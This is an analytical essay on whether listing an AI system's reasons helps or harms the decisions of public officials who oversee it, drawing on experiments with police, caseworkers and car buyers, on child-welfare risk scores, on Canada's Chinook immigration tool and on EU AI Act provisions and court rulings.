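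The results did not match the researchers' predictions that more persuasive explanations would lead people to follow the AI more often and make worse decisions. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they had read an explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but the difference was statistically significant only for the neutral version. The somewhat persuasive version came close to significance. The effect was weaker for the extremely persuasive version, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. They also took much longer to answer.

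The style that persuaded people was the sober one that agencies use, which should concern any agency worried about persuasion. If these results carry over, removing loaded words from a packet would not make its reasons less persuasive.

Marusich and colleagues then separated the trials on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, which suggests that they could tell them apart to some extent. Explanations weakened this ability. They increased reliance on wrong predictions by as much as on right ones, and sometimes by more. This is the pattern that critics describe, but the team found it in an exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had shown no change in accuracy, so it needs to be replicated before it is relied on. The explanations came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but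 the researchers compared them with those of newer models and did not expect the newer ones to change the result much.

### When the reasons agree with each other

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with stronger controls. The researchers showed 240 people in Germany and Austria listings for used cars, with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers. Three independent experts had settled the right answers beforehand. Each participant saw 16 cars, with advice on each from an AI, GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars from a pool in which the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

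Half of the participants saw a short written explanation with the advice. Separately, half saw two further verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. The table shows the effect of each addition, so the same 240 people appear in both pairs of columns.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Overall advice only | Separate verdicts also shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
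| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |

Explanations clearly raised the share of right advice that people followed. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Final decisions improved by about three percentage points, which narrowly met the test the team had registered in advance.

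Mishra and colleagues reject the idea that explanations improved decisions by helping people judge the advice, because the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The comparison is noisy, since each person saw only about four cars on which the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, following rose by 4.7 points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice. The data are compatible with pure persuasion and with a little learning, but they rule out any large gain in catching errors.

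The separate verdicts did clearer harm, all of it on cars where the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, participants shown both verdicts followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had arranged for it to be right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have treated two verdicts from one model as independent opinions. When the verdicts conflicted, participants behaved as though they had not seen them.

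If the software lists only the factors that raised a risk score, its reasons will always agree, whatever else the file contains. Suppose it lists a fall in income, a change of address and a lapsed claim. One model selected all three because they raised the score, but to the caseworker they look like three independent grounds for suspicion.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's warning

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, set out twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). One is that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. The Supervisor argues that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases, whereas oversight matters most in unusual ones, where an explanation may not expose the model's limits. Users can then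 become too confident in the system, and a coherent explanation can make a flawed model look legitimate.

The Supervisor supports this view with a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They were less accurate when given a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The Supervisor infers that simple, digestible explanations may encourage over-reliance, which would count against a list of three factors. But its account does not separate the harm done by the explanation from the harm done by the wrong recommendation, and Jabbour's experiment shows that a wrong recommendation can do a lot of harm without any added by an explanation.

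The same document later recommends that a system's decisions be explainable and that the people affected receive explanations clear enough to challenge a decision. The Supervisor warns agencies against counting an explanation as a safeguard in itself, but says only that the assumption "can sometimes be misleading".

### When following more advice is rational

Defenders can fairly reply that a person who can't tell right advice from wrong does best to follow whichever source is right more often, even though critics count each acceptance of wrong advice as a failure. The car buyers in Mishra's experiment overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right on about two thirds of those. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of its advice, but the best of the four groups scored 66.9%. An explanation that led them to override the AI less often therefore helped them overall, even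 though it also led some of them into mistakes.

The argument depends on the AI being better than the person, and a list of reasons doesn't show whether it is. In Matschak's experiment the advice was no better than chance, so nobody could gain by following it more often. A caseworker who is right more often than her software would become less accurate by doing so. An agency that knows its model outperforms its staff can show them the accuracy figures, which are direct evidence of this. Listing reasons raises agreement by the same amount whether or not the model is more accurate than the staff.

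An authority that keeps an official in the decision usually says she is there to catch the model's mistakes. If her best policy is to accept all of the model's advice, she delays decisions without protecting anyone from those mistakes. Average accuracy may also improve while the mistakes fall on different people, which matters because a tenant who wrongly loses his rent support suffers more than an office that overpays him by the same amount.

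Experiments can show whether reasons persuade or inform. Somebody who has learned from an explanation should be better at telling right advice from wrong, so she should follow more of the right advice and override more of the wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues plotted their groups on these two measures. The group that saw only the overall advice followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. The group that saw everything followed 77.4% of right advice and overrode 35.4% of wrong advice. For each percentage point gained on the first measure, people lost 0.88 points on the second, compared with the one point they would have lost if they had simply agreed more often with all advice.

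Eiband and colleagues propose another test that compares real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. In a benefit office, the empty version could list three true facts about the applicant that had hardly affected his score. If caseworkers followed the advice as readily with that list as with the real one, the content of the reasons would not be influencing them. Researchers could also attach equally convincing reasons to a more reliable system and a less reliable one, and see whether officials come to rely more on the better one.

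Feedback complicates that last comparison, because people may learn from the outcomes rather than the reasons, as the readers of book reviews in Bansal's experiment may have done. Marusich's participants also found out after each prediction whether they had been right, yet explanations still appear to have made them follow more of the AI's wrong predictions. Most caseworkers get less feedback than either group, since a man who is wrongly refused help with his rent may not apply again, and the caseworker may never learn of the mistake.

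## The view that officials follow their own judgement and reasons change little

Both earlier views depend on officials giving the listed reasons some weight, which a third group of researchers doubts. They argue that an experienced official usually forms her own opinion of a case, accepts advice that matches it, and otherwise looks for something she assumes the computer missed. In their view, whether she accepts the advice depends far more on whether it matches her opinion than on the reasons given.

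In the rent case, a caseworker who distrusted people who often moved house would withhold the money, and a colleague who liked the applicant would pay it, whether or not the screen listed reasons.

Researchers can test this view by separately varying whether the advice matches what officials already think and whether it comes with a reason. If the view is right, officials should follow advice much more often when it matches their own judgement, and adding a reason should make very little difference.

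### Dutch police officers and escape routes

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose which of two places on a map to go to to intercept the escaping suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on software that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

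Interviews had shown which place officers would expect to be right. In the robbery, they expected the one near the motorway, because they said that people who rob cash machines almost always flee that way in fast cars. The system recommended, at random, either the place they expected or the other one, and gave either no reason or a plausible one-sentence reason. The reason for the motorway was that robbery suspects often take it, and the reason for the other place was that a patrol there would keep the suspects out of the next town.

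They completed 294 scenarios in all, and after each one rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

| | No reason | One-sentence reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched officers' professional judgement | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |

Agreement raised trust by a statistically significant margin of about 0.38 points (p = .003). The increase from reasons was about 0.13 points and was not statistically significant (p = .328). Reasons also did not help measurably more with unwelcome advice than with welcome advice, although officials would seem to need them most when advice is unwelcome.

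Selten and colleagues conclude that officers' prior knowledge matters far more than explanations, but their data are less decisive. The 95% interval for the effect of reasons runs from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 0.40, which includes an effect as large as the one they estimated for agreement. The groups may also have differed by chance in a way that hid a benefit of reasons. Officers who saw welcome advice without a reason had more trust in technology generally (5.60 out of 7, against 5.03 to 5.16 in the other groups). The researchers think this difference was too small to matter, and that the welcome advice may have caused it.

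Officers also did not reject advice that went against their judgement. They rated their trust in it at nearly 5 out of 7, on the trusting side of the scale.

The link to behaviour is weaker still. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with odds of following it that were a little over a quarter higher. At that rate, the extra 0.38 points of trust that came with agreement would raise the odds by only about 10%. Agreement may also have influenced officers' choices directly, but the researchers didn't test that, or whether reasons made officers more likely to follow the advice. They left out of the analysis a group that chose without any recommendation, which could have shown how much the advice changed officers' choices. Neither place on the map was the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether reasons improved decisions.

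A larger American experiment did measure how far advice moves officials. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, asked 1,019 people with experience of police or legal work to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another serious crime. Participants then saw an estimate from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves, and could revise their own. The researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to the advice:

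weight = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If someone first says 40%, sees advice of 60%, then settles on 45%, the weight given to the advice is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. In Kennedy and colleagues' experiment, 79% of participants gave the advice a weight below 0.5. But participants gave about 6% more weight to the algorithm's advice than to the same numbers from the judge. Professionals therefore seem to discount advice because it isn't their own, not because it comes from a computer. One participant distrusted the algorithm because they had "no idea what it's calculating", yet gave its advice slightly more weight than average. The researchers did not test whether an explanation would have changed these results.

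### Retired officers and patrol maps

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, compared several kinds of explanation by asking 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to decide where the police should patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read invented notes from a police diary, picked a spot on a map, saw the AI's choice and then made a final decision. Some saw no explanation, while others saw text, visuals or both, covering the main factors, the AI's confidence and whether a similar case existed.

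No form of explanation helped either group to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Three other measures of "appropriate trust" also showed no effect. On average, the retired officers chose the correct spot about four times out of eight, and the members of the public about three times.

The retired officers who saw text and visuals together reported an average trust of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but they did not make better decisions. This may suggest that explanations can raise trust without improving judgement, but 12 people divided among four conditions are too few to establish it, and Mehrotra and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. Among the 180 members of the public, explanations had no detectable effect on trust (p = .479), though people who saw visuals, with or without text, found the explanations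 more useful than those who had none.

The design also made it hard for explanations to help. The researchers decided beforehand how trustworthy the AI would be in each round and whether it would be right. It was right in two of the four rounds in which they classed it as highly trustworthy and in two of the other four, so a participant who judged its trustworthiness perfectly would still not have known when to follow it. The diary notes pointed to the correct spot in five of the eight rounds, so a participant who followed only the notes would have beaten the average in both groups.

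Half of the retired officers wrote that they had worked out their own answer before looking at the AI's. Twelve members of the public wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work. Novices may have little judgement of their own to fall back on, so this view may describe experienced officials much better than it describes novices.

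### When people read the reasons

Whether people read the reasons at all may also depend on whether the AI agrees with them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people recruited online to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants decided once alone and again after seeing the AI's suggestion. They spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the person's first answer.

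This supports the idea that people skim reasons for advice they already accept. But when the AI disagreed with them, written reasons seemed to change their minds. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times higher with a written explanation than without one, though the interval is very wide, from 2 to nearly 22. Many of those switches were mistakes. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the explanations gave up a right answer for wrong advice 73% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice (77%).

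Some of that effect may come from the study's design. The researchers tested written explanations in a second round, with a different AI system from the one used for people who saw no explanation. The two systems were equally accurate overall but could have been wrong about different students. The analysis was also exploratory. Still, the finding is a reason not to extend Selten's result to everyone, since these participants had no professional judgement to defend.

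### How caseworkers talk about a score

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, give better evidence of how officials handle real cases than experiments with invented ones can. They analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to decide whether to investigate each one or close it. The county chose at random which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Those teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

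When the score matched what caseworkers had decided, they noted it and moved on. "If your decision is supported", one caseworker said, "you're good". The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's decision.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores useless. The screen also had a chart showing how often children with each score had to leave home. The caseworkers could have used it to see what a 12 meant, but they never discussed it. This suggests that adding information to a screen does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

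They took extreme scores more seriously, but when they disagreed with one, they usually explained it away. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to alcohol, or that it could not take account of what was in the new report. In one case the score was 19, close to the maximum, and the report alleged neglect. A caseworker pointed out that the boy had food and soap and had eventually got home from school, and the team closed the report.

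Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. Both teams had planned to close the report but acted on a high score instead (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Two is a small number, even given that only some of the 207 reports came with a score. Across the reports, they also found no association between the score and the decision to investigate (p = .72), which would be surprising if caseworkers had been following the score.

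Extreme scores may matter more in other settings. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 children in Northampton County. Seeing a score changed decisions about the children at highest risk but changed little else.

The Douglas County tool gave no reasons for its scores, so caseworkers guessed at them, sometimes wrongly. One thought that a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records at all. Supporters of listed reasons could fairly say that a list would have corrected this mistake. A list might have led the team to take the score more seriously, but it might equally have helped them argue for dismissing it, by showing them the exact factor they thought irrelevant. We can't tell which from the transcripts, because nobody in those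 meetings saw a list.

### Overriding scores that were wrong

If officials rely on their own judgement, they should sometimes catch a bad score without being given reasons. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test this. In August 2016, the county introduced a score from 1 to 20 to help child abuse hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so staff saw miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

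The tool flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, because after investigation social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

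Staff could have done all this without noticing that a score was wrong. They had information from the call and could still open the county's records, which held the correct history. Anyone who formed their own view from these sources would often have reached the decision that a correct score supported. Some differences between the two scores also arose because case details changed after the call, so the recalculated score may have included facts that emerged later. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

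Staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases that the correct model would have flagged, up from 58%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of the same fault, found slight automation bias where closing a case needed a supervisor's approval. Staff there combined the score with their own judgement, which supports a milder claim than the view that advice matters only when it agrees with them.

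The hotline staff saw no reasons beside the scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that adding them could have either helped or harmed staff's judgement. A line reading "earlier reports: 0" for a family with a thick file would have exposed the fault at once. But staff might have taken it as an accurate summary and never opened the file.

### Officials who resist good advice

Selten and colleagues conclude from their police experiment that officers who weigh advice against what they know can stop a faulty system from doing harm. But the same habit also leaves their own errors uncorrected, because a fair recommendation will look wrong to a biased official. A caseworker who distrusts people who frequently move house will accept a model that makes the same mistake and distrust a better model that gives these applicants low risk scores. Reasons are unlikely to help in either case if she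 judges them, like the score, by whether they match her own view.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow algorithmic advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they hold about a group. Selten and colleagues report that the study found advice did not override people's existing stereotypes, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. The evidence about officials is weaker than it is often made to sound, because the pattern appeared among members of the public but not when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They repeated it shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, and they suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

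There is also evidence that a score can reduce unequal treatment. Katherine Rittenhouse (2026) found that the Allegheny tool narrowed the gap between Black and White children in how often staff investigated reports and how often the authorities removed children from home. Fogliato and colleagues had found no change in the gap after the tool was introduced, though staff decisions were more equal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. The two analyses differ on the size of the effect, but Rittenhouse's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials accept only advice that confirms what they think. It does not show that any individual gave up a prejudice, since a county's average can change when staff defer to the score in cases they find difficult.

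An agency cannot assume that its staff will correct the model's errors, or that the model will correct theirs. That depends on whether officials and the model make the same mistakes. Staff can catch an error only if they have information or experience that the model lacks. If both learned from the same past decisions, they are likely to agree on the wrong answer, and each will seem to confirm the other.

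### What long use might do

Most of this evidence comes from officials who were new to the software. The police officers had never used the mock system, and the Colorado meetings took place soon after the county introduced its score. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, such as aviation. A caseworker who disagrees with a score in the first month of using it may stop questioning it after five years in which it was nearly always right.

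Staff turnover could have the same effect sooner. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to decide from the records before they had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired afterwards would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) gives some cause for concern, because it reports that among child abuse hotline staff, less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived.

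Some of this difference may reflect senior workers' caution rather than over-reliance by newcomers, because senior workers were far more likely to send a case for investigation whatever its score. New staff may also be right to follow a score while they are still learning. The worry is that once the senior workers retire, an office may be left with staff who have never decided a case without the software. If officials ignore reasons because they trust their own judgement, these staff may respond to a list of reasons more like Spillner's online participants than Selten's police officers.

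## The view that reasons are owed for accountability, whatever they do to accuracy

People who hold this view would want the authority to give reasons even if research showed that listing them made no difference to caseworkers' accuracy, because other people need them too. An applicant who is refused help with his rent has to decide whether to appeal. A supervisor has to judge whether the caseworker is doing her job properly, and if the applicant appeals, a court has to rule on whether the refusal was lawful. None of them can do this without knowing what led to the decision.

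Judges have taken the same view of decisions that involved no risk score. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada*, an article by the Canadian law firm Perley-Robertson, Hill & McDougall, cites the 1999 case of Baker, in which Justice L'Heureux-Dubé held that important decisions should generally come with written reasons. She wanted them for fairness and so that a court could review the decision properly. Neither purpose depends on written reasons improving officials' decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC applies the same argument to software in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that people who can't see why a decision went against them can't challenge it, and that organisations using the software may escape scrutiny.

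Reasons given for accountability can also improve accuracy, because applicants can spot mistakes that officials miss. In the rent case, another man's closed claim had raised the applicant's score. The caseworker might miss that, but if the refusal letter mentions the claim, the applicant will know it isn't his. An experiment that measures only the official's decision doesn't count these later corrections. But the applicant has to appeal to get the mistake corrected, and he may fall behind with his rent while he waits. An applicant the office overpays has little reason to report the mistake.

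### Three readers

The caseworker, the applicant and the auditor need different explanations. The caseworker needs a short one that points her to things she can check in her twenty minutes. The applicant needs to learn which facts counted against him, what part the software played and how to appeal. The auditor, who may examine thousands of decisions over several weeks, needs the model's weights and cutoffs, its error rates for different groups, and a log of what each caseworker saw and did.

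Auditors benefit least from a short list of reasons. Dutch inspectors could identify the faulty weight in the probation service's risk tool because they could compare the software's formula with the published one.

The applicant's right to reasons also doesn't determine whether the caseworker should see them. An agency could store the model's main factors, let the caseworker decide without seeing them, and send them to the applicant with the refusal. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions goes further by not telling the employees who review benefit advances that a model referred the case.

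Defenders of on-screen reasons can argue that the caseworker signs the decision and has to justify it. If a score of 0.71 tipped her towards refusal and she doesn't know what produced it, she can't give an honest account of her own decision. This is a good argument against showing officials a score without reasons, but an agency could solve the problem equally well by not showing them the score.

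### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, two rulings by the EU's highest court and British data protection guidance all deal with explanations, but they differ in what they provide and to whom.

| Rule | For the official | For the person affected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information for interpreting the output, and the ability to override it | Nothing directly | Apply from 2 December 2027 to most systems that officials use |
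| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing directly | An explanation of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, with doubts about older systems |
| Ruling on passenger screening (C-817/19) | A duty to review every match against objective criteria | Enough understanding to decide whether to go to court | Decided in 2022 |
| Ruling on credit scoring (C-203/22) | Nothing directly | An account of which personal data counted, and how | Decided in 2025 |
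| Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner | Warnings against both over-reliance and undue distrust | An explanation of the result and of how the organisation runs the system | Advice to organisations |

Article 13 of the EU's amended AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give the agency instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. The instructions must include information for explaining or interpreting the output only "where applicable". Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Neither article requires a list of reasons for each case, so an agency might comply with good training and clear accuracy figures.

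Article 14 also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. But a caseworker can know about the bias and still have it, and the article sets no limit on how often officials may follow wrong advice. Amendments in July 2026 weakened the Act's separate duty on staff training. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, but now they only have to support its development (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

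The same amendments postponed Articles 13 and 14, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement, migration and access to essential services.

Article 86 gives the applicant the right to ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an agency takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so a caseworker's involvement doesn't remove it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to his health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that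 Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with an existing right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and covers only high-risk systems.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). But under the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), if a high-risk system was already in use before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems meant for public authorities comply, whether or not the design changes. A benefit office with an older system could argue that it need not answer an applicant's request for an explanation until then. It could also point out that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The applicant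 can reply that Parliament and the Council postponed other provisions by name, but not Article 86.

### Passenger screening and credit scores

In its 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out much more fully what each reader needs. Under an EU directive, computers compare booking records with police databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff at a national passenger information unit then review each match before passing it to the police or another authority. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, cites a European Commission figure that five out of six matches are false.

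The Court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading. Staff need objective criteria for checking whether a match is sound and whether it is discriminatory. They must not pass on a match if their review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion. If the human review and the computer's result differ, the police must give preference to the human review where applicable. The unit also has to keep records of both stages.

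The authorities need not show a traveller the criteria while they are handling the case, but the traveller must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case reaches court, the judge can examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. The traveller can too, except where there is a threat to state security. The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national regulator can inspect them.

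The Court also ruled out machine learning that changes the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that nobody might be able to understand why such a program had produced a match, which would make the human review pointless and could deprive the traveller of an effective remedy. The prohibition may not cover a model that stays fixed after training, but such a model can be just as hard to understand. An agency might offer a list of main factors to address that difficulty, but the list would help only to the extent that it accurately described what the model did.

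The Court also held that the criteria must take account of "exonerating" circumstances as well as "incriminating" ones. This is awkward for short lists, because if software names only the factors that raised a score, the reader will see none of the facts in the person's favour, even if they affected the score.

In the credit ruling, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the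 result. For the rent applicant, that might be "If your declared income had fallen by 20% instead of 40%, your score would have been below the cutoff." If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The British Information Commissioner's guidance likewise concentrates on explaining decisions to the people they affect. It covers responsibility separately, so that people know who ran the system and whom to ask for a human review. The applicant could not learn this from a score or three risk factors.

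### Citizens' trust

Another reason authorities sometimes give for explaining decisions is that the public will trust them more. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested this with two invented cases, a visa refusal in which the official had little discretion and a suspicion of welfare fraud in which the official had much more. He compared two kinds of openness, giving outsiders access to the algorithm and explaining its result.

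Explanations raised trust more than access did. They raised trust in the algorithm and, partly, in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not consistent across the two cases, so an authority can't assume that explanations will raise trust in every kind of decision.

Even a large and consistent effect would not show that the decisions were better, because Grimmelikhuijsen measured how trustworthy the decision seemed to people who read about it. A mistaken refusal can come with a clear and plausible explanation, which may make the official seem more credible even if he checked nothing. If the explanation also persuades a wrongly refused applicant to trust the authority and not appeal, the authority loses a chance to discover its mistake. Accountability requires an explanation that helps the applicant object when he has grounds to, and a good one may well lower his trust in the authority.

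### Copied reasons

The accountability argument assumes that the reasons in a written decision are the official's own. A caseworker who follows the recommendation could paste the three listed factors into the refusal letter. The applicant, the caseworker's supervisor and a judge would then read the model's factors as the caseworker's reasoning, and none of them could tell whether she had opened the file. If the list also misstated what produced the score, the letter would be wrong about both the caseworker's reasoning and the model's calculation.

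A long dispute in Canada shows how hard it can be to challenge copied wording. Chinook is a tool that officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) use to process visa applications. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that IRCC officers created it to get around long delays in the department's main case system. The public learned about it from court documents. According to the Federal Court of Canada, one Chinook module offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant.

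Immigration lawyers object that officers use stock phrases without addressing the evidence. One firm, Sobirovs, complains that officers refuse applications while ignoring documents the applicant submitted, and don't explain why they rejected contrary evidence. The firm represents applicants, and its complaint doesn't establish how common such refusals are.

IRCC replies that critics have misunderstood the tool. Its briefing for a parliamentary committee, *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), describes Chinook as a simpler way to display a client's information, with no AI and no built-in algorithm for making decisions. An official told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that officers decide applications one by one, and that the department standardised the wording with the industry and clients to make refusals easier to understand. This is a reasonable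 defence of shared wording, since a thousand applicants who fail to show enough savings can fairly be sent the same sentence. The sentence becomes a problem when an applicant did show enough savings and the officer never checked.

Canadian courts have mostly examined the decision and paid little attention to the tool. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022) notes that in Ocran, the first judgment to mention Chinook by name, the court found the officer's reasons reasonable. In another case, an officer refused to let an Iranian man visit his common-law spouse and their children in Vancouver. The officer's notes were short and used stock language, but both sides accepted that such language is sometimes appropriate, and the Federal Court of Canada did not find the refusal unreasonable.

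The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that an applicant must show how the tool affected the decision in his own case, since courts will not act on speculation. It regards cases such as Safarian as harder, because the officer's notes on a study permit were largely stock language and suggested little engagement with the application. An applicant who has only those notes can hardly prove where the words came from. Auditors may also have difficulty. Chinook can flag applications with risk indicators or keywords, and IRCC's *CIMM* (2024) states that these appear in the notes on an individual file but the department does not track their use globally.

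IRCC has since announced that it will attach officers' decision notes to some refusal letters, according to GetGIS's *IRCC Launches Policy to Add Officer Decision Notes for Visa Refusals*. That will help applicants whose officers wrote their own notes, but for the others the notes will only repeat the stock phrases in the letter.

According to IRCC, Chinook makes no recommendation, so the officer reaches a decision and then chooses the words for it. A caseworker with an explanation packet sees the reasons before deciding, so they may influence the decision as well as the letter. The passenger ruling's requirement to keep records of both stages offers some protection, because an auditor could compare what the software displayed with what the official wrote. Identical wording would not prove that the official had done no work of her own, but an office where it appeared in nearly every refusal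 would need to explain why.

### Reviewers who exempt the agency

An agency can also use the official's presence to avoid stricter rules. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the US Department of Homeland Security of doing this with its immigration enforcement tools. Froude is an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward but wrote in a personal capacity.

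Froude's complaint is about the definition of "high-impact" AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to such systems, including an impact assessment, adequate staff training and a chance for people to appeal. A system counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The department's public inventory lists several tools that the policy presumes to be high-impact, but classifies them as not high-impact because the department does not rely fully on their output. Froude argues that almost any tool could escape the safeguards this way, as long as a human makes the final decision.

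One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower, made by the defence company Anduril, that detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents when it classifies something as a person. The department answers that the system does no more than alert agents when something it was trained to recognise is present. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

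The department has a point about checking, because an agent can look at the picture and see whether it shows a person, much as a factory worker can look at a circuit board. But Froude's point about selection still holds, because agents review only what the tower has flagged. A correct alert can lead to an arrest, so the tool can greatly affect people's rights even if agents never accept a false alarm.

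Her more general claim, that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it, goes too far as a basis for classification. An official can be influenced to some degree and still decide mainly on other grounds. The child welfare teams in Colorado discussed each report before seeing its score, and rarely changed a decision afterwards. That evidence came from recordings of real meetings, and an agency that claims its staff decide independently could collect the same sort of evidence. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

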